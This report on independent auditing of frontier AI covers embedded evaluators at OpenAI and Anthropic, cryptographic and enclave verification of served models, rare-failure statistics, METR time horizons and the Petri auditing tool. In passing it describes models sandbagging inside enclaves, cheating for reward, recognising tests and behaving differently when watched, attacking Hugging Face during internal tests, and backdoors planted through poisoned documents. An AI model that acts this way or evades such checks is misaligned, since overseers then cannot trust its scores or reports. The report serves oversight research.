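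OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research can explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as an essential part of the pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. This limit on redaction is more explicit than anything in Anthropic's announcement.

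OpenAI's rule about conversations with staff is more troubling. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects the company from one employee's mistaken remark, but it also lets OpenAI withhold the kind of evidence that is hardest to find in documents, such as a team's private doubts about a test. Apollo may at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

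Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's four voluntary agreements but considers them a retreat from Altman's promise. Anthropic's terms sound broader, although METR's study there shows that "employee-like" access can still come with limited access to systems and heavy redaction. The two companies can't be compared fairly until evaluators at both have published their findings.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also need employees to feel free to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, five weeks before it announced its agreements, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

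OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

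Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company may have good reason to punish careless handling of secrets, even when the recipient is a trusted evaluator. But either way, other employees could become more cautious with evaluators because they know a colleague linked his dismissal to such contact. An evaluator who interviews them might mistake their silence for a lack of problems. Written rules on what staff may tell evaluators, agreed before an assessment starts, would reduce this risk.

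### Dependence on the host

METR does not take payment from the companies for these assessments, but it does accept free use of their models. In the six-day investigation at OpenAI, it used credits worth about $400,000. METR acknowledges in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with developers. Its investigators knew that their report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

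METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported a conclusion, and six months later it questioned whether the company had already crossed a threshold. Anthropic continued to give it access, which is somewhat reassuring. But METR accepted Anthropic's overall rating of the risk in both reviews, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if it told a single host company that its models were too dangerous to use.

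Apollo is close to OpenAI in a different way, through joint research on deceptive behaviour, and it has already tested OpenAI's methods for preventing that behaviour. This work gives Apollo useful knowledge of the models it will examine, but Apollo might find it awkward to report a problem that its earlier work missed. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address jobs and financial ties more easily than loyalty to a shared project.

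Small teams are another weakness. METR's study of acceleration took about six person-months, in a company whose research changes every week. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings barely influence decisions. It proposes organising the work around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or refute. This would suit a small team, provided the company does not choose only claims it expects evaluators to verify.

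More staff would help, and so would methods that others could repeat. After Anthropic's announcement, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Another team would find it hard to reproduce METR's interviews and its readings of ambiguous data, but could easily repeat its calculations from the test scores if Anthropic shared the same data.

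## Verifying claims without revealing secrets

Even when a company gives an auditor access to its model, the auditor has to know that the model it tested is the one customers use. The company also has to keep its weights and training data secret, and the auditor has to do the same with its test questions.

Companies have a financial reason to swap models without telling customers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several ways they could save money, such as switching to a smaller model at busy times, compressing the weights or using a cheaper hidden prompt.

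### Comparing answers from two services

An auditor can send the same prompts to the model it tested and to the public product, and check whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model. Single answers won't match, because models choose words partly at random, so the auditor has to compare many. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If *k* is a score for how similar two answers are, then

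MMD² = average *k* within service A + average *k* within service B − 2 × average *k* between A and B.

If both services run the same model, answers from different services are as similar as answers from the same service, and the result is close to zero. To check whether a larger result could be due to chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two groups and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much.

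With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of changes to a model, so it missed a typical change almost one time in four. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, because their answers differed from those of Meta's published weights. If all 31 had run those weights unchanged, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would have flagged one or two.

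The test is much worse at detecting subtle changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test's power to detect compressed copies of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, no better than the false alarm rate. Power also fell to about 5% when a provider sent only a fifth of requests to a substitute. If a share *p* of the answers comes from the substitute, MMD² shrinks to *p*² of its full value, which is 4% when *p* is one fifth. The auditor would then need roughly 25 times as many answers.

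A positive result doesn't prove that anyone swapped the model, either. Running the same weights on different software can change the answers enough to trigger the test, even at a reputable provider. A company could also evade the test by recognising the auditor's account and sending its requests to the genuine model, which is another version of the manipulated answers discussed earlier.

Repeating the calculation is a stronger check. An auditor who has the weights, the full prompt and the random seed can run the model again and compare the results, allowing for small rounding differences between machines. Song points out that customers of a closed model never have these things.

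### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read. The hardware contains a secret key that it uses to sign statements about the software running inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit around this:

1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a new encryption key. The hardware signs a fingerprint of the image together with the key.
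2. The company and the auditor each check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of software they trust. The company then encrypts its weights, and the auditor its test code and questions, so that only this enclave can open them.
3. The enclave runs the test and outputs a single overall result.
4. The hardware signs a statement that ties the result to the fingerprints of the weights, test code and questions. The statement goes into a public log.
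5. The company later serves customers from an enclave too. This enclave compares the weights with the log, refuses to run any others, and attaches a signed statement to each answer.

The auditor learns the score and confirms that these exact weights produced it, without seeing the weights. The company never sees the questions. Without the last step, the result would apply to a file the company might never use.

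Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics processors (GPUs), and ran Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They had to compress the model to fit it into memory.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Score on a knowledge test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enclave, compressed model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Similar processor without an enclave, compressed model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
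| GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. Using the enclave roughly doubled the cost, and the lack of a GPU accounts for most of the remaining gap. At 1.84 tokens per second, a million-token test would take more than six days. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as small as fivefold on GPUs that support enclaves, but they hadn't built such a system. The non-profit OpenMined used enclaves for evaluation in 2023, but Schnabl and colleagues consider that work hard to generalise or reproduce.

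Another problem is that the design lets a company prove that a compressed model came from the full one, and then serve the full one. The two may behave differently, so the compressed model's test results may not apply to the full model, even with a signed record showing that one came from the other.

Everyone still has to trust the hardware maker, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. Running the audit on two makers' hardware would protect the result if one maker's hardware had a flaw, but the weights and questions could then leak from either.

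The signature also identifies the code but doesn't show that it is safe. Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that an auditor compares the signed fingerprint with fingerprints of public source code, so somebody has to read that code. In November 2026, OpenRouter, which passes customers' prompts to many AI providers, disconnected three providers after a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone using them. One of the three apparently ran only enclave-based services. The sample is too small to show that enclaves are less secure, but they evidently don't make a provider trustworthy by themselves. OpenAI said the same month that it was testing enclave-style protection for users' prompts.

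### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing its inputs. An AI company first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. It can then prove that those weights produced a particular answer. Auditors can check the proof without trusting a hardware maker. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a system of this kind called FlashProve.

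A simpler check shows why verifying a computation can take less work than repeating it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large grids of numbers. Suppose a company claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each grid has *n* rows and *n* columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about *n*³ steps. The auditor can instead pick a random list of numbers *r* and check whether

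*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*,

which takes about *n*² steps. If *C* is wrong and the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime *q*, the check passes by luck with a probability of at most 1/*q*. Proof systems extend this idea to a whole model and use the commitment so that the checker doesn't need the weights. They become zero-knowledge when they also mask the numbers that the checker sees.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, on a small model. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reported results for a new system and compared it with FlashProve.

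| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 18.8 MB | Yes |

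Proving an answer with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it. According to Song, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary deployment needs to process the same text. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM for a model and text of the same size, but about 19,000 of its proofs together would reveal the weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

The systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the next token after a 1,024-token passage. Another option covers every token of a reply but tests less strictly whether the model chose each one. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices and where the reply ended.

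At Sable's price of 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens, proving one of AISI's 50-million-token hacking attempts would cost about $780, while AISI paid about $10 to run one on a much larger model. But an auditor who only wants to detect whether a company has swapped in a cheaper model doesn't need a proof of every answer. If the company used the cheaper model for 5% of its answers, the chance that a random sample of 59 would include at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. Proofs for 59 answers would cost less than $4. The company would have to record its answers before learning which ones the auditor had picked, and the auditor would have to count a missing proof as a failure.

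Rounding is a harder problem than price, because ordinary models use decimal arithmetic whose results vary slightly with the hardware and the number of requests being processed at once. Sable and FlashProve instead prove the computations of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text, and scored 81.8% on a knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original. The proof applies to the product only if the company serves customers the whole-number version.

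Song's alternative checks random parts of the computation as the product actually runs it, and allows for rounding. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half the computation for every answer and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% would require about 6.6 times as much computation for proofs. *Towards Verifiable AI* also describes spot checks that take milliseconds to verify, but each proof reveals some of the model's weights.

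### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof of training data as any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier of what data produced a set of weights. Such a proof would establish whether the developer trained the model on a given corpus, which an auditor can't determine by searching the corpus.

The company keeps a transcript of the training run, consisting of its settings, the order of the data, and regular checkpoints. In the basic check, described in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), the verifier loads one checkpoint, trains it on the recorded data up to the next, and compares the result with the saved copy. A large difference means the record is false. Rounding normally causes small differences, so a dishonest company has some room to make small changes undetected.

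Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) notes, so the verifier has to sample. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats 30 chosen at random, using 3% of the original compute. If the company falsified 100 segments, the chance of catching it is about 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. If it falsified only one, the chance is 3%. One segment could easily hold the 250 poisoned documents that installed a backdoor in the experiments described earlier.

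Choi and colleagues add two checks that require less computation. A model briefly fits the data it has just seen unusually well, so the verifier can test whether a checkpoint fits the data listed just before it in the transcript this well. The company also commits to a random seed in advance, which makes it harder to construct a false transcript afterwards. If the seed also determines the starting weights, the verifier can confirm that the company didn't train the model on other data before the recorded run.

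These checks expose the company's secrets to the verifier, who needs the actual weights and data to repeat a segment. Zero-knowledge proofs could solve this in principle. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested a system on models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Committing to the weights took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, and the proof for a 512-token sample took 15.7 seconds for the smallest model and 130.6 for the largest. At the largest model's rate, one prover would need about 8,000 years to cover a trillion training tokens, so these proofs can also be used only for spot checks.

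### What a valid proof leaves open

A correct signature or proof doesn't show that the test was good. If a model sandbags inside an enclave, the hardware still signs its low score. If the questions are too easy, or the testers gave the model too small a budget, signing the result doesn't make it less misleading. Secrecy can make this worse, since outsiders can't criticise questions they aren't allowed to see.

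A training transcript can also be incomplete, because it may describe one model accurately while the company trains another that it never mentions. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that chips log snapshots of the weights. The company would then have to supply a transcript that explains each snapshot. This would work only if every large group of chips kept such logs.

A proof about one service also cannot rule out that a different model is running elsewhere. The models that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's internal tests, so proofs covering every answer from ChatGPT would not have revealed the attack. Even for the service it covers, Song's proof shows only that the provider has a valid record of the computation, not which machine did it or when.

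### Access levels and on-site auditors

The other way to protect secrets is to control who sees them. A taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts on how to do this. Its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), adopts three access levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Other access |
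| --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 (black-box) | Final answers and refusals | Basic documents |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Word probabilities, unedited written reasoning, some internal activity, fine-tuning | Hidden prompts, the company's evaluation results |
| AL3 (white-box) | All weights and internal activity, with the ability to change them | Training data, threat models, details of the computing infrastructure |

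AL2 includes fine-tuning, which Casper and colleagues class as white-box access, so a contract that grants "grey-box" access could be read as including fine-tuning or excluding it. The report divides each level by type of access, which could help auditors request less access. For example, an auditor searching the training data might need AL3 for the data but only AL1 for the model.

Hurel and colleagues also match types of access to seven security risks, including theft of the model, stolen login details and access that continues after an evaluation ends. They recommend giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time. They don't say how much access is enough for an evaluation, which is what auditors and companies most often disagree about. Google, which would have to grant such access, supported the project.

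Letting a few auditors on site usually takes fewer resources than making a whole product provable. Even if the auditor asks for only 59 proofs, a company using Sable would have to serve every customer the whole-number model. When handling 32 requests at a time, that model produced text at 79% of the speed of an ordinary compressed version. An auditor on site could compare a fingerprint of the tested weights with a fingerprint of the weights on the production servers, and could ask staff what other models exist.

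A company could change the weights after an auditor's visit, and outsiders would have to trust the auditor's account. Enclaves and sampled proofs are therefore most useful between visits, or where one side would never let the other's inspectors in. Anthropic suggests that proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development between parties that might be rival companies or governments.

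## Auditing at scale: rare failures, cost, time and AI auditors

An on-site auditor can confirm which model a company is running but cannot read everything the model writes. A popular product may handle billions of requests, while a typical test set has hundreds or thousands. Even the hardest tests are becoming too easy for models, and companies release new models faster than outside teams can examine them.

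### Ten thousand clean tests

Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of conversations, and an auditor runs *n* independent tests. The chance that every test comes back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at the usual 95% confidence, the auditor sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

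*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Clean tests | Failure rate could be as high as | Possible failures in a billion conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. But an auditor who wants to rule out even a few thousand failures needs a million tests. AISI paid $10 for each attempt at a hacking puzzle, and at that price a million tests would cost $10 million.

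The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. If an auditor writes 100 scenarios and runs each one 100 times, and the model's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, the 10,000 results provide little more information than 100 independent tests would. The limit is then about 3% instead of 0.03%. The tests must also resemble real use, and the auditor must recognise a failure when one occurs.

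### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

A clean result contains more information than the 3/*n* rule uses. A model's output is partly random, so a prompt that gets a refusal in one test might still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. Two prompts can both look safe in a single test even though one is a thousand times more likely to produce a harmful answer.

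Most of the danger tends to come from a few unusually effective prompts, and a larger number of prompts will include worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that the worst elicitation probability grows in a regular way. If *p*(*n*) is the probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, then for large *n*

−ln *p*(*n*) ≈ *C* × *n*^(−*k*),

where *C* and *k* are constants that the auditor estimates from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a chance of 10⁻⁶ of producing the harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk to two thirds of its size. The formula implies that it will shrink by the same factor with every further tenfold increase, to 2.67 at 10,000 prompts and 1.78 at 100,000. The worst prompt in 100,000 would then succeed about 1.7% of the time, although nobody had seen any prompt in the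 test succeed.

The researchers tested this method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from samples of 1,000 or fewer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

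A tenfold error could still change whether a company releases a model, since a 1% chance of success and a 10% chance require different safeguards. The forecasts are more useful for detecting that a risk is growing than for estimating its exact size.

Small risks also add up even when no single prompt is very dangerous. If 500,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^500,000, or about 99%.

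The cheapest way to measure an elicitation probability is to read the probability the model gives to one specific harmful answer, which requires grey-box access. An auditor with only black-box access has to ask the same question many times. Jones and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, collecting at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million answers in total. They suggest saving money by stopping early on prompts that are clearly not among the worst.

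Nobody has verified these forecasts at the scale of a real product. The largest jump Jones and colleagues tested was about a thousandfold, whereas going from 1,000 tests to a billion conversations is a millionfold. They expect the method to extend that far, but in one application its forecasts tended to be too high, and the error grew with the size of the jump. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find uses that no tester had considered.

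A forecast also does not show what the failure would look like. For that, an auditor needs examples, which are hard to find by chance. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods of training a model to generate realistic examples of its own rare misbehaviour. No earlier training method beat the simple baseline of collecting real examples by ordinary sampling and then fine-tuning the model on them. If a behaviour occurs once in a million answers, collecting ten examples this way would take about ten million answers.

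### Putting tests where the risk is

Auditors can get more from a limited number of tests by concentrating on risky uses. Suppose 10 million of a product's billion conversations concern dangerous subjects. If an auditor runs all 10,000 tests on these subjects and finds no failures, at most about 3,000 of the 10 million conversations could go wrong, compared with a limit of 300,000 from testing at random. But the auditor learns nothing about the other 990 million conversations, and has to either assume they are safe or test them too. Usage records can help auditors choose by showing which subjects produce the most harmful conversations.

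Auditors can also save work by carrying results over from one model to a similar one. This is safe for capability results when two products share the same weights, as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 do. It is harder when a model has been updated. Suppose the old version passed a million tests, which by the 3/*n* rule puts its failure rate below 0.0003%. The auditor then sends 1,000 prompts to both versions and finds that they behave the same way every time. By the same rule, the new version's behaviour could still have changed on up to 0.3% of prompts. The evidence that the new version rarely fails is therefore about a thousand times weaker, unless the auditor has some other reason to think the update didn't change the relevant behaviour.

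Evidence that a model lacks an ability carries over more easily to weaker models. If a strong model cannot complete an attack with a generous budget, a weaker model from the same family probably cannot either. Anthropic used this reasoning when it applied its argument about Opus 4.6 and automated research to all its less capable models. A weaker model can still be better at a particular task, so the auditor should repeat at least the tests most closely related to the danger.

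### Time horizons

Capability tests have the opposite problem, because models now succeed too often. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which the model would have a 50% success rate. It does not measure how long the model can work by itself.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

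chance of success = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^β],

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. With a horizon of two hours and β = 1, for instance, a model would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

Results vary a lot around the average. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

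To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of these took people eight hours or more. Soon afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 solved so many of the tasks that METR could barely measure its horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR came to consider any measurement above 16 hours on that collection unreliable.

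In November 2026, METR added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. They also warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

One reason is the cost of human work. To time two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, METR would need 3,200 hours of specialist labour. At $300 an hour, it would pay $960,000, not counting failed attempts. If the models' horizon is 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it will pass 32 hours in less than a month. Tasks that take a working month, or about 160 hours, would remain longer than the horizon for about nine months. Timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would take 16,000 hours and cost $4.8 million.

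The horizon also depends heavily on how researchers treat the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every assumption tested, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 24 hours might then really be anywhere from about 10 to 55 hours, so the measure is better for following a trend than for deciding whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold.

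Even the trend in AI time horizons needs careful interpretation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for models as tasks taking 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Tasks with automatic scoring are also tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that horizons at 80% success, estimated from general benchmark scores, were 33 times longer than the figure from work inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one from work inside Google. These estimates were extrapolations, not METR's measurements, and METR has long cautioned that models do worse on messier tasks. Still, an auditor who wants to know what a model can do inside a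 particular company should measure it there.

METR is trying out tests that should stay useful as models improve. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each had eight hours to make the same training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Since participants can keep improving the program, a better model can still get a better result. But this was a pilot with one task, and it doesn't show how using either model compares with working unaided.

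### Days, money and people

A time-horizon test takes METR about 1,000 runs, with six attempts at each task. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but the process takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need repairs, and several people have to check whether the model cheated. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, which would not have been long enough for METR's procedure.

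New models arrive quickly. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If five developers each released major models at that pace, there would be 24 a year. A team that spent two weeks on each would need 48 weeks a year for this one kind of test, leaving little time to build harder tasks. METR does not promise to test every model, and its list of recent models without a published time horizon has included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

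Computing power often costs less than labor. AISI's twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest network cost roughly $2,000 in total, based on the median price. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the most limited kind of audit costs $300,000 or more, and much of the difference presumably pays for labor.

There seems to be no published count of people qualified to do this work. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies. He argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI have six people each, far too few to meet this standard.

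### Auditors made of software

AI models could do some of the work. The best-known tool for this is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025 and, according to Anthropic, has used to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A Petri audit has five steps:

1. A researcher writes a short instruction in ordinary language, such as "find out whether the model will hide a mistake from its manager".
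2. An auditor model invents a situation to fit. It writes the hidden instructions, plays the user, and makes up the results when the model under test uses a tool.
3. The conversation continues for a set number of turns, and the auditor model can go back to an earlier point to try something else.
4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for deception, flattery and other faults.
5. People read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

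In a first trial, Anthropic ran 111 such instructions on 14 models, for a total of 1,554 combinations. People would have needed far longer to write and play out that many conversations. The tests are also fairly safe because the auditor model has no real company or computer to work with.

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations* reports that the third version of Petri separates the auditor model from the model under test, so researchers can customise each. It also reports that AISI has used Petri as a major part of its own tests. Anthropic has since given the tool away. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documentation includes an example in which one Claude model audits GPT-5 mini and another judges the result. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Petri works alongside Bloom, a second tool that examines a single behaviour in more depth.

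Evidence on how much such tools find is mixed. In AuditBench, summaries of Petri conversations made the AI investigator slightly worse at finding planted flaws. Petri's broad set of scenarios may have missed flaws as narrow as favouring one country's interests. AI review has done better when people knew what they were looking for. In METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

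Models are still poor at deciding what to test. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. That matters for Petri because judging whether a reply was manipulative is more like scoring an argument than checking a program.

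### Blind spots and unreliable auditors

A judge model may overlook the same faults as the model it is judging, especially if one company trained both on similar data. The usual remedy is to use several judges. When Anthropic tested changes to Petri on ten models, it used auditor models from two companies and judges from three.

This helps less if the judges make the same mistakes. If three judges each miss 20% of bad transcripts and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same one only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But if 10% of the bad transcripts contain a kind of misconduct that no judge recognises, the judges will together miss at least 10%, however many the auditor adds. Models from different companies share some habits, such as the tendency in *EvalDetectBench* to judge conversations with Claude as more realistic.

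Comparing the judges with human readers can reveal shared blind spots, but the overall rate of agreement is a poor measure. If one transcript in a hundred shows deception, a judge that clears every transcript agrees with a perfect reader 99% of the time. People should also read a random sample of the transcripts that the judge cleared, because reading only those that look worst will reveal its false alarms but none of its misses. If a sample of 300 contains no bad transcripts, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of bad transcripts among all those the judge cleared.

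An audit might also fail because of the auditor model, which could have hidden aims or judge a model from the same family too leniently. A more ordinary risk is that it makes mistakes, as METR's AI agents did in the Hugging Face investigation. It can also steer a conversation into a situation so unusual that the audited model's replies show little about its normal behaviour.

As with human teams, testing the software on a mix of models with and without planted flaws would show how reliable it is. Auditors can also keep full transcripts, so that people can check findings against what the model wrote, and repeat part of the audit with another company's auditor model. These steps don't fully solve the problem for the most capable models. In Meridian Labs' example, the judge is much stronger than the model under test, but no stronger judge is available for the newest frontier model, except perhaps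 an unreleased one from the same developer.

### Making a simulation convincing

To reduce evaluation awareness in Petri's tests, Anthropic rewrote the instructions to make the scenarios more plausible and added a filter that screens out unrealistic messages. Both changes made the ten models less likely to show signs of recognising a test.

In later research, Anthropic gave the auditor model hidden instructions, tool descriptions and program code from products in use, so that it had less to invent. The researchers measured the "realism win rate", or how often an AI judge finds a simulated conversation more realistic than a genuine one. If the judge could not tell them apart, the rate would be 50%. In tests of whether models cheat for reward, the added materials raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

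The models cheated about as often as before, which could mean that the artificial settings had not been distorting the results much. But 32.8% is still well below 50%, so the models might have recognised the improved tests too and behaved accordingly. The judge and the model under test may also differ on what looks real. An auditor could try to separate these explanations by suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and checking whether it then cheats more.

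The simulated user matters as well as the setting. Krywko reports that in August 2026, researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned this in their written reasoning, but newer ones do not. An auditor model should therefore play many kinds of user, including ones with no apparent interest in AI.

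### Monitoring after release

Real use is the most realistic test of a model. Chiodo wants auditors to sample how a model behaves when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real conversations do not let anyone anticipate new problems.

Suppose a model fails once in 10 million conversations. Ten thousand tests before release have a 0.1% chance of revealing this. If the product then handles 100 million conversations a day, it will fail about ten times on the first day. A monitor that screens every conversation and catches half of all failures has a 99.9% chance of catching at least one of those ten (1 − 0.5¹⁰), provided that staff can pick it out from the false alarms. Reading a random sample would be much less effective, since even a million conversations would probably contain no failures.

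This kind of monitoring suits harms that a company can correct after a few cases, such as dangerous medical advice. It works much less well for catastrophes, where the first failure may do the damage. For these, Jones and colleagues suggest watching for near misses. A company could estimate the elicitation probabilities of real requests as they arrive and track the largest. If the largest rose from one in a million to one in a thousand, the company would have a warning even if every user had received a harmless answer. It could also forecast how much longer the product could run before the risk became unacceptable. Because the forecasts would use real requests, they would adjust as users and attackers changed their behaviour, but they would cover only the kinds of failure that the company had thought to define.

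## Who may audit, who pays and what the law requires

Most of the audits described so far took place because a company agreed to them. The company usually chooses the auditors and decides what they may see, and sometimes it also pays them. New laws and pledges are beginning to limit this control, though mostly for catastrophic risks.

### Four ways to appoint an auditor

| Arrangement | Example | What the developer controls | What could distort the findings |
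| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen and paid by the developer | Commissioned safety tests | Choice of auditor, fee, access | The auditor wants to be hired again |
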